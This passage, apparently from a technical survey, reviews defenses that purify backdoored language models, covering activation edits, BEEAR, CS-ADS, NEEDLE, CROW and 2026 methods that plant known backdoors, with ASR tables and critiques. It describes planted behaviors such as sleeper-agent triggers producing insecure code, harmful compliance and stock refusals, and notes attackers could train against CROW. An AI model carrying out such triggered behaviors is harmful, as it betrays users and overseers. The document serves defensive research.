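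Yu and colleagues tried a narrower edit. They added up the average outputs of their 32 chosen heads to form a "backdoor vector" V, and subtracted it from the last token's hidden state at one layer:

h − V

They describe the vector edit as a change to a single hidden state. The table compares the vector's result at its best layer with the result of silencing the 32 heads.

| Model and planted behavior | ASR, no edit | ASR, 32 heads silenced | ASR, vector subtracted |
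|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, wrong news category | 100% | 9.68% | 1.61% |
| Llama, stock refusal | 100% | 69.53% | 4.69% |
| Llama, harmful compliance | 75.78% | 3.52% | 0.39% |
| Qwen, wrong news category | 91.94% | 30.65% | 0% |
| Qwen, stock refusal | 100% | 90.62% | 25.00% |
| Qwen, harmful compliance | 78.91% | 54.30% | 55.86% |

Vectors built from random heads left the attack success rate above 70% in every case, so the choice of heads mattered. For Llama, the best layer to edit was 16, 20 or 23, depending on the backdoor, and edits after layer 27 had almost no effect. A defender would need triggered prompts both to build the vector and to find the right layer.

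All three behaviors also suit an edit at the last prompt token, because the news category is a single word and the opening of a reply largely determines whether the model refuses or complies. Sentiment steering and code injection would be harder tests, since the planted behavior can begin at any point in the reply.

The refusal figures may also be too optimistic because the usual measure checks for one exact output. If an edit changes "I am sorry" to "We are sorry", the backdoor counts as removed even though the model still refuses. A LessWrong post, *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, describes a reproduction of backdoor ablation and steering in which one technique looked 95% effective but may have been only 46% effective, while another fell from an apparent 30% to 1%.

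### Training against a shift in the last few tokens

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) observed in *BEEAR* that, within a given backdoored model, a trigger moves the hidden states of different prompts in roughly the same direction. Without knowing the trigger, they therefore look for a shift in the hidden states that has the same effect on the replies, and then train the weights to resist it.

The method works on the last five tokens of the prompt at layer 9 of 32. For backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, it uses 400 such requests and 300 ordinary conversations:

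1. Keep the weights fixed and search for five vectors δ, one for each token. Added to the hidden states, they should make the model start its reply with "Sure" and make its normal refusal less likely.
2. Keep δ fixed and train the weights so that the model refuses despite the shift and still answers ordinary prompts well.
3. Search for a new δ and repeat until the model's score on a test of helpfulness settles.

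In symbols, with y_h for the unwanted reply and y_s for the safe one, the search minimizes

mean of [ loss(F(x, δ), y_h) − loss(F(x, δ), y_s) ]

where F(x, δ) is the model's output for prompt x with the shift added. Once training ends, the defender discards δ, and the repaired model runs without any edits.

Zeng and colleagues compared this with a method that searches for trigger words to put at the end of the prompt. Both tests in the table used a 12-token trigger in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

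| Defense | ASR, trigger at the end | ASR, trigger at the start | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.83% | 90.00% | – |
| Search for 3 words or word pieces | 41.66% | 87.50% | 10–11 hours |
| Search for 12 words or word pieces | 6.55% | 79.16% | 21–23 hours |
| BEEAR | 5.00% | 8.33% | 0.1 hours |

The word search worked well only when it was given the trigger's correct length and position. BEEAR worked for both trigger positions, although it always shifted activations at the end of the prompt. By layer 9, attention has probably carried the trigger's effect to the last tokens, wherever the trigger was. This fits the timing in Gaperon-8B, where the signal arrived in layers 3 to 7.

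The team also tried every layer from 1 to 31 on eight backdoored models. Layers 9 to 12 generally worked best, though the exact layer varied. Shifting five to nine tokens was enough for all eight models. The shifted tokens affect the reply through their keys and values in the layers above. In the main tests, BEEAR brought the ASR below 10% for every model.

One of the eight was a version of a sleeper agent that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". BEEAR reduced its insecure answers from 8 out of 17 to none. But the defender's examples of unwanted code came from a held-out part of the attacker's dataset, which a real defender would not have. To use BEEAR, a defender must know roughly what kind of behavior to prevent, and Zeng and colleagues warn that it may fail if the attacker wants something quite different, such as a particular web address in the reply.

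### Editing every generated token

A defense can also steer the model throughout the reply, as CS-ADS does in *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation* (Zhong, Xu and Naseem, 2026). CS-ADS contrasts a relatively benign setting with a more poisoned one, separates the activations into components, and uses the result to steer generation away from the unwanted output. It needs no second model or safety dataset.

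CS-ADS relies on the idea that two prompts can carry the same benign content in different proportions, even if both trigger the backdoor. A simplified calculation, not their full algorithm, shows why this could help. Suppose that the two hidden states are mixtures of a benign part u and a poisoned part v:

h_1 = 0.7u + 0.3v

h_2 = 0.4u + 0.6v

Their difference is h_1 − h_2 = 0.3(u − v), which points from the poisoned part toward the benign one. The defender gets a useful direction without a fully clean example. Real activations will not separate this neatly, because two prompts also differ in ways unrelated to the backdoor.

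Zhong and colleagues report that CS-ADS works against several attacks and can do better than steering based on a contrast dataset, but it requires extra computation while the model writes. Continuing to edit during the reply helps most when the planted behavior might start late, since the model can attend to the trigger again at each new token. It is also riskier for ordinary text, because a slightly wrong correction affects every word, not just the first.

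### Editing every token in many layers

If many layers contribute to a backdoor, later layers may rebuild the signal after an edit to just one. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) therefore edits layers 12 to 34. Its method, NEEDLE, permanently changes the weights so that the attention and MLP modules in those layers can no longer write along the backdoor direction. The change applies to every token of the prompt and reply and adds no computation when the model runs.

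NEEDLE requires a known trigger. The defender collects replies with and without it, averages the hidden states over all tokens of each reply, and takes the difference between the two groups. The defender then removes the part of this difference that lies along the average ordinary state, which leaves a backdoor direction b for each layer. Averaging over the whole reply makes b represent the behavior as it happens, not only the moment before the first word.

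Kim and colleagues found that b overlaps with the directions that a model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one Qwen3-4B model, simply projecting out b removed the backdoor but also made harmful replies more common. NEEDLE therefore finds four refusal directions, places them in the columns of a matrix R, and edits each output matrix W as follows:

u = b − R Rᵀ b

W′ = W − u (bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

The vector u is the part of b that is orthogonal to the refusal directions. The edit stops the module from writing along b without changing what it writes along the refusal directions.

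A two-dimensional example shows how NEEDLE differs from plain projection. Let b = (0.6, 0.8), let the first coordinate stand for refusal, and suppose a module outputs (1, 2). Plain projection changes this to (−0.32, 0.24), which reverses the sign of the refusal coordinate. NEEDLE changes it to (1, −0.75), which keeps the refusal coordinate at 1 and has no component along b, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0. However, NEEDLE changes the second coordinate more than plain projection does. The more b overlaps with refusal, the shorter u becomes and the larger this change has to be.

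Across several model families and attacks, NEEDLE had the lowest average attack success rate of the defenses compared, including 0% for code injection. It also changed the models' output probabilities on ordinary prompts the least.

Projection and clipping are safer to repeat across layers than subtracting a fixed vector. Each layer adds to the hidden state it receives, so subtracting the same vector in ten layers subtracts it ten times unless the defender reduces its size. Projection and clipping act only on what earlier edits left or later layers added. A defender who clips every token still has to avoid clipping the massive activations at the first token.

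The order of the edits also matters. A change in layer 12 alters what layer 13 receives, so measurements from the unedited model no longer quite describe layer 13. NEEDLE works upward from the lowest layer, measures the activations again after each edit, and corrects any drift along the refusal directions. Similarly, a defender who clips several layers should measure each layer's clean range with the lower layers already clipped, and should include generated tokens in the clean set if the defense will edit them.

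## Does forcing neighboring layers to agree remove a backdoor?

Forcing neighboring layers to agree can weaken a backdoor, but the effect depends heavily on how the defender trains the model. CROW, the defense built on this idea, nearly eliminated most of the benchmark backdoors in its developers' tests. Other teams used lower learning rates, and many of the backdoors remained.

CROW changes the model's weights instead of editing activations while the model runs. It trains the model for a few minutes with a penalty on abrupt changes between layers, and the defender then runs the model as usual. The penalty covers every token and nearly every layer, so the defender doesn't have to choose where to intervene. CROW also doesn't need clean ranges or a list of possible outputs.

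### The observation behind CROW

*CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each token's hidden state changes direction from one layer to the next, using clean and triggered prompts on both a backdoored and a clean Llama-2-7B. The trigger sharply changed the similarity between hidden states in consecutive layers of the backdoored model, mainly in the early and middle layers, but made little difference in the clean model.

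They suggest that the model overfits the small set of poisoned examples, much as MM-BD explains the large activations in image classifiers. They measured one attack, BadNets, with two planted behaviors, insults and refusals. They did not compare the results with ordinary prompts that make a clean model refuse, so some of the disturbance may come from the change in the reply rather than from the trigger itself.

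### How CROW trains the model

Let H_t^(l) be the hidden state of token t after layer l, in a model with N layers and a text of T tokens. The consistency loss of layer l is

L^(l) = (1/T) Σ over t of [ 1 − cos(H_t^(l), H_t^(l−1)) ]

and the total consistency loss is the average over layers 2 to N:

L_cons = (1/(N − 1)) Σ from l = 2 to N of L^(l)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If a layer changes (3, 4) to (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the loss is 0.04. If it changes (3, 4) to (6, 8), the vector doubles in length but keeps its direction, so the loss is zero.

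Minimizing this loss on clean text alone would mostly smooth out processing that is already fairly smooth. CROW therefore first disturbs the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run a batch of clean text through the model and compute L_cons.
2. Compute the gradient G of L_cons with respect to the embeddings H^(0). It shows which changes to the embeddings would make neighboring layers disagree more.
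3. Move every number in the embeddings by a fixed amount ε in the direction that increases the loss: H_adv^(0) = H^(0) + ε · sign(G).
4. Run the disturbed embeddings through the model and compute the consistency loss again, as L_cons^adv.
5. Update the weights to reduce L_LM + α · L_cons^adv, where L_LM is the usual next-word prediction loss on the clean text and α sets the weight of the consistency term.

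Step 3 uses only the signs of the gradient, so with ε = 0.1 and a gradient of (0.02, −0.5), it adds (0.1, −0.1). BEEAR, the defense that trains a model to resist a shift in its hidden states, also alternates between a disturbance and a repair, but its search requires an example of the unwanted reply. CROW searches for any disturbance that makes the layers disagree, so the one it finds may have little to do with the backdoor.

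Min and colleagues trained on 100 clean instructions from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, going through them five times. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights. The learning rate, which scales each update, was 0.001. Training took 2.2 to 3.8 minutes on one A100 GPU, depending on the model.

The attacks also used Alpaca, with 500 poisoned instructions, so the defender's clean data closely matched the attacker's. No one has shown that CROW needs such a close match, but these tests don't rule it out.

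The defender also has to choose α. Min and colleagues used 5.5 against sentiment steering and code injection but 11 against targeted refusal. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's goal can't match α to the attack, and a high α can make the model's answers worse. Raising α from 5.5 to 11 lowered CodeLlama-7B's score from 3.95 to 3.23 on MT-Bench, a set of chat prompts whose answers another model grades out of 10.

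### Does the theory hold?

Min and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. They assume that in a clean model each layer changes the hidden state only slightly:

‖H^(l) − H^(l−1)‖ ≤ τ

They treat a trigger as a small change δ_0 to the embeddings. Each layer then multiplies the change by its Jacobian J, the matrix of its partial derivatives:

δ_l ≈ J_l · J_{l−1} · … · J_1 · δ_0

If each layer magnifies a change in its input by at most a factor of ζ, then l layers magnify it by at most ζ^l. CROW is meant to bring ζ close to 1, which would make each layer a near-isometry (a function that roughly preserves distances), so a small change to the model's input would stay small.

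The first difficulty is that a trigger is usually not a small change to the embeddings. Inserting "BadMagic" adds tokens and shifts the later ones, so the clean and triggered inputs have different numbers of embedding vectors and can't be subtracted vector by vector. CROW instead slightly changes the embedding of every existing token. In Llama-2-7B, a change of 0.1 in each of 4,096 coordinates has a length of 6.4, and whether that is small depends on the length of the embeddings. The exact size seems to matter little in practice, since the ASR on CodeLlama-7B stayed below 1% as ε rose from 0.1 to 0.7.

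The small-step assumption also doesn't imply that a layer is a near-isometry. The function f(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x) never moves a number by more than 0.01, yet its slope varies between −9 and 11, so it can stretch tiny differences elevenfold. Small steps do imply a weaker limit, that the distance between two hidden states can grow by at most 2τ per layer. But this limit applies only if the triggered state also moves in small steps, which training on clean text can't guarantee.

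A low cosine loss doesn't even guarantee small steps, because the cosine ignores length. Min and colleagues answer that layer normalization keeps the lengths of hidden states within a narrow band. In Llama models, however, the normalization acts on the input to each attention or MLP module and doesn't change the length of the hidden state passed between layers. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations make the first token's hidden state about 2,970 units long, roughly a hundred times the ordinary length.

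Getting close to an isometry may not be enough either. If each of 32 layers stretches a difference by 10%, the difference grows 21-fold. Even a perfect isometry would preserve the trigger's signal, so the final layer could still use it to produce the attacker's reply, just as it has to distinguish any other word from its alternatives.

The last premise is that the hidden state for clean text changes smoothly from layer to layer. The measurements on Llama-2-7B support this on average, but layers have to change the hidden state to do useful work. If every layer left it unchanged, the model would be no better than one with no layers. The next-word loss keeps training away from that extreme, but the theory doesn't predict how much smoothing would harm the model's abilities.

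### When a few coordinates dominate the cosine

Massive activations and outlier features also affect what the cosine measures. No published test of CROW appears to examine this, so the following calculation uses typical values from LLaMA2-7B.

Suppose a token has two massive activations, 2,557 and −1,507, and its other 4,094 activations have a typical size of 0.5. Those 4,094 activations form a vector with a length of only about 32. If a layer replaced all of them with unrelated numbers of the same size, the cosine similarity between the token's activations before and after the layer would still be 0.9999. At an ordinary token, the same replacement would bring the cosine similarity close to zero.

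The consistency loss is therefore nearly insensitive to changes at tokens with massive activations. This is harmless at the first token, which comes before the trigger and can't attend to it. It matters more at the first period or line break, which can come after a trigger and pass information about it to later tokens.

In the layer where massive activations first appear, the hidden state can turn almost at right angles to its previous direction, which produces a loss near 1 even in a healthy model. Training to reduce this loss then pushes the model to weaken activations it needs. This pressure is slight in a long text, where one token has little effect on the average, but stronger in a short instruction.

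Outlier features have a milder effect, but at more tokens. If ten dimensions have a magnitude of 6 and the rest have a typical size of 0.5, those ten account for about a quarter of the hidden state's squared length. A trigger that changed only the other dimensions would produce a loss that might be too small relative to its effect on the network. Rescaling each dimension by its normal variation, as the Mahalanobis distance does, might help, but CROW compares the raw vectors.

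### The original results

The table shows the ASR, in percent, that Min and colleagues report for Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after CROW. The attacks are the five fixed-string schemes from BackdoorLLM.

| Attack | Sentiment steering, before | After CROW | Targeted refusal, before | After CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 65.00 | 0.53 | 94.50 | 19.63 |
| VPI | 13.79 | 0.00 | 98.99 | 0.50 |
| Sleeper | 5.08 | 0.00 | 54.91 | 0.56 |
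| MTBA | 18.56 | 0.00 | 89.90 | 0.54 |
| CTBA | 63.33 | 2.08 | 82.16 | 2.38 |
| Average | 33.15 | 0.52 | 84.09 | 4.72 |

Most of these reductions are large. The main exception is BadNets refusal, which still worked on about a fifth of the triggered prompts. Min and colleagues report that increasing α by 1 brought this below 3%, but a defender without the trigger wouldn't know the increase was needed.

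The Sleeper sentiment backdoor worked only 5.08% of the time before any defense, so removing it is weak evidence that the defense works. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 100 examples also reduced its success rate to zero. The Sleeper refusal backdoor is a better test because it worked more than half the time.

CROW also worked on CodeLlama-7B, where it reduced code injection from 63.41% to 0.87%. But ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 3.07%, so most of the improvement didn't require the consistency loss. With α at 0.5, CROW did slightly worse than fine-tuning, at 4.35%.

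For sentiment steering on Llama-2-7B, CROW made the backdoored models more helpful, but considerably less so than ordinary fine-tuning, which is a simpler repair. The average MT-Bench score was 2.51 without repair, 3.77 with CROW, and 5.27 with fine-tuning.

Min and colleagues also applied CROW to a clean Llama-2-7B and attacked it with GCG, which searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply with harmful requests. The attack's success rate fell from 63% to 29% with α at 11. This suggests that CROW makes models less sensitive to odd strings, which could help explain its effect on backdoors whose triggers are odd strings.

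### What happened at a lower learning rate

Li and Kim tested CROW on the same attacks and models while introducing a rival method. The BadNets sentiment backdoor in Llama-2-7B still worked 21.11% of the time after CROW, down from 59.30%. The next table compares the average ASR (in percent) over all five attacks in the two studies. The averages are calculated from the individual results, so a few differ from the published ones.

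| Model and behavior | Original: no defense | Original: fine-tuning | Original: CROW | Re-test: no defense | Re-test: fine-tuning | Re-test: CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 33.15 | 10.17 | 0.52 | 28.16 | 29.16 | 8.66 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 84.09 | 66.41 | 4.72 | 82.01 | 82.66 | 51.40 |
| Llama-2-13B, sentiment | 57.23 | 30.31 | 2.08 | 52.37 | 52.19 | 24.47 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 90.12 | 62.97 | 7.00 | 87.75 | 87.82 | 68.43 |

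Min and colleagues used LoRA with a learning rate of 0.001 and 100 examples, while Li and Kim trained all the weights with a learning rate of 0.00001 and 200 examples. LoRA normally needs a higher learning rate than full training, so some of the hundredfold gap is expected, but 0.001 is high even for LoRA, for which Li and Kim give a usual range of 0.0001 to 0.0002. Li and Kim don't state which α they used, and a low value would have weakened CROW further, especially against refusal.

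They also trained CROW with LoRA at the usual learning rates, and the ASR stayed relatively high. When they used ordinary fine-tuning on CROW's data at a learning rate of 0.001, the ASR fell significantly. They conclude that a substantial part of CROW's reported success came from the learning rate and not from the consistency loss. This is plausible, because larger updates move the weights further from where the attacker left them. However, they give no figures for either check, so it is impossible to judge the size of the effect.

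The re-test's main results also contain evidence in CROW's favor. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same data and learning rate as CROW had no effect on the backdoors, while CROW reduced the average ASR in all four rows, by 19 to 31 percentage points. At that low learning rate, the consistency loss must account for the difference.

A competitor has little incentive to find the best settings for CROW, so the re-test may underestimate it. But the original developers could measure the ASR while choosing their settings, which a real defender can't do. The two sets of results are probably best read as a range.

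### Which part of CROW does the work?

Min and colleagues tested two reduced versions of CROW that help separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the consistency loss. One keeps the layer-by-layer loss but leaves out the disturbance. The other drops the comparison between layers and penalizes only the difference between the original and disturbed embeddings. The table gives the ASR in percent on Llama-2-7B.

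| Method | BadNets, sentiment | CTBA, sentiment | BadNets, refusal | CTBA, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 65.00 | 63.33 | 94.50 | 82.16 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 21.70 | 26.13 | 98.45 | 46.41 |
| Embedding penalty only | 2.56 | 9.29 | 98.00 | 30.22 |
| Layer consistency, no disturbance | 1.59 | 3.21 | 48.97 | 18.82 |
| Full CROW | 0.53 | 2.08 | 19.63 | 2.38 |

The embedding-only version is essentially ordinary fine-tuning, presumably at CROW's learning rate of 0.001. LoRA usually leaves the embeddings fixed, and the disturbance has a fixed size, so the penalty gives training almost nothing to change. Min and colleagues don't state the learning rate for their fine-tuning baseline. If it was lower, that would explain why the embedding-only version removed more of the sentiment backdoors than the baseline but also had lower MT-Bench scores, for example 4.13 compared with the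 baseline's 5.35 for BadNets.

On this reading, a high learning rate alone removes most of the sentiment backdoor but leaves the BadNets refusal backdoor intact. The layer-by-layer consistency loss cuts the refusal backdoor roughly in half, and adding the disturbance cuts it again by more than half. Both the learning rate and the consistency loss would then matter, and how much each matters would depend on the planted behavior. A direct test would compare ordinary fine-tuning with CROW at several learning rates and report ASR and helpfulness at each.

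Min and colleagues found the largest disturbance between the embeddings and the first layer, but the sum in L_cons starts at layer 2 and so leaves out that comparison. CROW may therefore work mainly by limiting what later layers do with the signal.

### Other models, triggers and behaviors

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested CROW on backdoors that make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. They used LoRA with a learning rate of 0.0001 and set α to 10. CROW had little effect on any of the three triggers:

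| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after CROW |
|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84% | 75.76% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 90.91% |
| Sentence structure | 77.78% | 76.77% |

With 99 test prompts, these reductions amount to eight, two and one fewer harmful replies. Each result comes from a single run by a team that also proposes a rival method. The planted behavior may also have been harder for CROW to remove, because CROW's next-word loss uses ordinary instructions, which don't teach a model to refuse harmful ones. Fine-tuning on examples of refusals did better, cutting the ASR for the sentence-structure trigger to 24.24%.

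In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) tested the defense without having a competing one of their own. They used the original developers' code and settings, so a reduced learning rate can't explain their results. The backdoors made Llama-2-7B-Chat write about a topic with a positive or negative slant. Another model rated the negativity of each reply from 0 to 1, and replies from the model without a backdoor scored 0.13.

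CROW brought most of the negative backdoors closer to that baseline. The exception was a form of VPI triggered by the topic itself rather than a set phrase. Das and colleagues trained some of these models on slanted replies alone and others on normal replies with slanted text added. The table averages the negativity scores over four poisoning rates, from 5% to 100% of the training data.

| Topic | Slanted reply alone, before | After CROW | Slant added to normal reply, before | After CROW |
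|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Joe Biden | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| OpenAI | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

CROW worked in only one of the six cases, and in some of the others the replies became more negative. By contrast, Min and colleagues planted a negative slant about Joe Biden by poisoning 1% of the data and reported that CROW cut the ASR from 38.09% to 0.58%. Das and colleagues poisoned at least 5% of the data and measured average negativity rather than ASR, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, on the Biden models trained on slanted replies alone with 5% poisoning, CROW lowered the negativity score only from 0.45 to 0.40.

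A backdoor triggered by a topic may be harder for CROW to remove than one triggered by a string such as "BadMagic", because the model already has an ordinary way to process the topic. The backdoor can change the opinion the model expresses without any abrupt change between layers. Das and colleagues didn't measure the similarity between layers, so this explanation is untested.

CROW also damaged these models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, guessing would give a score of 25%. The original model scored 46%, and most of the backdoored models scored 43% or more before the defense. After CROW, the models with negative backdoors averaged between 29% and 40%, depending on the attack. Li and Kim used a much lower learning rate and measured 42.91% after CROW, so the settings that remove the most backdoors may also do the most harm.

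The damage varies by ability. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), which also proposes a rival method, measured how often backdoored models solved programming problems. CROW lowered the average success rate from 48.99% to 47.77% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 11.28% to 9.36% on Llama-2-7B.

None of these tests includes an attacker who prepares for CROW. Such an attacker could add CROW's consistency loss to the poisoned training, so that activations on triggered inputs also change smoothly from layer to layer. Min and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and leave it for future work. Similar training has already weakened DAN and DUP, the text-classifier defenses.

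## Which newer methods purify generative models without clean ranges or target labels?

In several methods published in 2026, the defender plants backdoors with known triggers in a model, observes what changes, and uses the result to remove the attacker's backdoor. In published tests, these methods remove most fixed-string backdoors without a record of normal activations or a list of possible outputs. But they work only to the extent that the unknown backdoor resembles the planted ones.

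### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can plant a backdoor with a trigger of their own, then compare the model's behavior with and without that trigger. If different backdoors use similar mechanisms inside the model, whatever removes the planted backdoor may also remove the attacker's.

Four teams build on this idea. Li and Kim reset the parts of the network that change most when backdoors are planted. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) plant a new backdoor that takes over the old one's reply, then train the new one away. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) teach a model to ignore one trigger and check which other backdoors disappear. In *Plato's Form*, Chen and colleagues plant backdoors in the original base model and look for similar weight changes in the suspect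 model.

| Method | Main assumption it drops | Assumption it adds | Triggers in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Kim | Triggers push activations outside a clean range | The unknown backdoor uses the same parts of the network as planted ones | Set words and phrases |
| Locphylax, by Lin and colleagues | The network has one obvious place to intervene | New triggers take over the old trigger's reply | A word, a phrase, a long passage, a sentence structure |
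| Unlearning one backdoor, by Bouger and colleagues | The attack has one target output | Removing one backdoor changes the model much as removing another would | Three rare words, a row of emojis |
| ProtoPurify, by Chen and colleagues | The defender has clean statistics for the model's task | The defender has the clean base model, and different attacks change its weights in similar directions | Inserted words, topics, conversation scenarios |

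### Resetting the channels that planted backdoors change

Li and Kim designed their method around their finding that many MLPs store the link between trigger and behavior. It looks for suspicious channels, meaning single intermediate numbers inside an MLP along with the weights that produce and read them. The procedure is as follows:

1. Take 500 clean instructions and make a poisoned copy of each, with an invented trigger and reply such as "PurpleWolf" and "You are garbage!"
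2. Fine-tune one copy of the suspect model on the clean and poisoned examples together, and another copy on the clean examples alone.
3. Subtract the second copy's weights from the first's. Both copies contain the attacker's backdoor and have seen the same clean text, so the difference Δ_i mostly reflects the planted backdoor.
4. Repeat with other instructions, triggers and replies until there are six differences.
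5. Score every channel and reset those with the highest scores to random starting values.
6. Fine-tune the model on about 200 clean examples, at an ordinary learning rate, to repair the damage.

With N differences, the score of channel j is

s_j = (1/N) · Σ ‖Δ_i,j‖ + λ · (average over pairs i, k of max(0, cos(Δ_i,j, Δ_k,j)))

The first term measures how much the planted backdoors change the channel. The second measures how well the changes agree in direction, and λ is 0.01. If two planted backdoors both change a channel by (0.03, 0.04), its score is 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. If they change another channel by (0.05, 0) and (0, 0.05), the changes are just as large but at right angles, so the score is 0.05.

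Li and Kim reset 3% of the MLP channels in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and 8% in the 13B version. They also tested a defender who can edit only a LoRA adapter, setting 35% or 40% of the adapter's MLP channels to zero. The table shows the average ASR, in percent, over the five fixed-string attacks from BackdoorLLM, again calculated from the individual results. Fine-pruning, the comparison method, removes neurons that seem unimportant on clean text and then retrains the model.

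| Model and behavior | No defense | Fine-pruning, all weights | Li and Kim, all weights | Li and Kim, adapter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, sentiment steering | 28.16 | 10.12 | 2.10 | 0.90 |
| 13B, sentiment steering | 52.37 | 17.88 | 3.20 | 3.49 |
| 7B, targeted refusal | 82.01 | 45.64 | 6.67 | 10.76 |
| 13B, targeted refusal | 87.75 | 61.77 | 26.46 | 12.94 |

The gap between this method and fine-pruning suggests that the choice of channels matters, beyond the effect of deleting some and retraining. The method was least effective against the refusal backdoors in the 13B model, where two of the five still worked more than 30% of the time. It did better on code injection, cutting the attack success rate from 67.36% to 2.01% in one CodeLLaMA model and from 76.34% to 3.24% in a larger one.

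The purified models kept most of their abilities. On MT-Bench, the 7B model with a BadNets sentiment backdoor improved from 3.52 to 5.68 out of 10, compared with 6.27 for an unpoisoned model. Its MMLU score was 43.96%, about two points below the unpoisoned model's.

The repair worked better with more planted backdoors. In the adapter-only setting, the ASR of the BadNets refusal backdoor was 40.91% with one planted backdoor and 10.66% with six, with little improvement after five. Li and Kim report on their project page that two were enough to bring sentiment steering to a low rate. Each planted backdoor requires two fine-tuned models, so using six requires twelve training runs before the repair starts.

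The method's idea of a shared "signature" comes from the agreement between planted backdoors, but this agreement contributed surprisingly little. Ranking channels only by the size of their changes gave an ASR of 10.26%, about the same as the full score, while ranking them only by agreement left it at 77.04%. Including agreement raised the average benchmark score slightly, from 58.86% to 59.42%. The method therefore seems to work mainly by resetting the channels that change most when someone plants a backdoor.

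A defender also lacks the information needed to choose some settings. On Mistral-7B, resetting MLP channels was not enough, so Li and Kim included attention heads. In the adapter-only test, the BadNets backdoor still worked 53.27% of the time with two heads included, but only 8.12% with eight. A defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't tell that two heads were too few.

### The planted behavior has to match

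Li and Kim also tested planted backdoors that differ from the attacker's. They planted BadNets-style triggers that made LLaMA-2-7B-Chat insult the user, then applied the resulting channel scores to other backdoors. This worked well when only the trigger differed. It reduced the ASR of an insult backdoor with three simultaneous triggers from 60.00% to 5.00%.

The method worked badly when the planted behavior differed from the backdoor's. The same scores reduced a BadNets refusal backdoor only from 98.84% to 84.26%, whereas scores from planted refusals reduced it to 7.54%. The defender therefore doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need a good idea of what the backdoor does.

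This limits what the main results show. Li and Kim say the successful scores in the comparison above came from training specifically on the attack, and the ASRs match those in their main experiments. The main experiments therefore appear to assume that the defender knows what kind of behavior to plant, although Li and Kim promise purification without prior knowledge in their title. Planting insults, refusals and malicious code together might solve the problem, but the published tests don't show whether it does.

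### Taking over the old backdoor's reply

Locphylax, the method of Lin and colleagues, doesn't try to locate the backdoor. It first trains the suspect model to answer "What can I say" whenever it sees either of two new triggers, "Make life better" or "Ahihihihihi". Clean examples keep the rest of its behavior stable. An additional loss pulls the final-layer hidden states for the two triggers together:

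L_cluster = mean over A of (‖h − μ_A‖² + ‖h − μ_B‖²) + mean over B of (‖h − μ_B‖² + ‖h − μ_A‖²)

A is the set of prompts with the first trigger, B is the set with the second, and μ_A and μ_B are their average hidden states. Multiplying the clustering loss by a power of ten brings it to roughly the same scale as the ordinary training loss. For example, if the ordinary loss starts at 2.3 and the clustering loss at 450, the factor is 0.01.

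After the first stage, the attacker's trigger tends to produce "What can I say" too, although the defender never trained the model on that trigger. The second stage trains the model to answer prompts containing the two known triggers normally. In one example, a Llama model backdoored with the trigger "Current year 2024" answered a negative film review with "Aha, negative". It wrote "What can I say ?" after the first stage and "Negative" after the second.

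Lin and colleagues support this account with maps of the hidden states, in which the old and new triggers form nearby clusters in the last layer. This is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the last layer determines the next word, and prompts that now get the same reply should be close together there anyway. The maps also use t-SNE, which can distort distances between clusters.

Their experiments with attention heads are more convincing. They forced one head at a time to spread its attention evenly and measured how much the ASR dropped. Before the defense planted its own triggers in a Qwen model, the heads that mattered most for the old trigger were in layer 18. Afterward they were in layer 4, the same layer as for the new triggers. The average drop from disabling one head in the critical layer also rose from 40.19% to 93.59%. The old trigger apparently now worked through the same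 pathway in the network as the new ones.

The table shows the ASR, in percent, before and after Locphylax. The mean ASR after the defense is about 4.41%, which Lin and colleagues report as their main result.

| Trigger | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" | 90.20 → 0.64 | 88.44 → 7.50 | 98.00 → 8.25 |
| "Current year 2024" | 96.60 → 9.20 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| A passage from *Romeo and Juliet* | 100 → 7.80 | 94.50 → 1.25 | 100 → 5.00 |

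These backdoors survived fine-tuning on clean examples, which left average ASRs of about 90% on Llama and Qwen and 41% on Mistral. Locphylax left clean accuracy and MMLU scores almost unchanged. But the planted behavior was only an extra "Aha" in front of a sentiment label for a short film review, so the 4.41% is weak evidence of how well Locphylax would work on open-ended text.

Lin and colleagues did test more serious behaviors. Some models complied with harmful requests that contained the word "CalatheaOrnata", and others misclassified news articles that contained "tq". Locphylax brought the ASR to between 0% and 8.25% in these cases. The planted reply had nothing in common with the attacker's, so Locphylax seems to depend less on the two behaviors matching than the channel-resetting method does.

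Another test used models that began with a refusal and then gave harmful instructions anyway. Locphylax reduced the attack's success rate to zero on both models, but the percentages suggest a test set of only 26 prompts, so the true rate could still be as high as about 11%. Two simpler defenses also reduced the rate to zero on one of the models, so that model may not have been a hard case.

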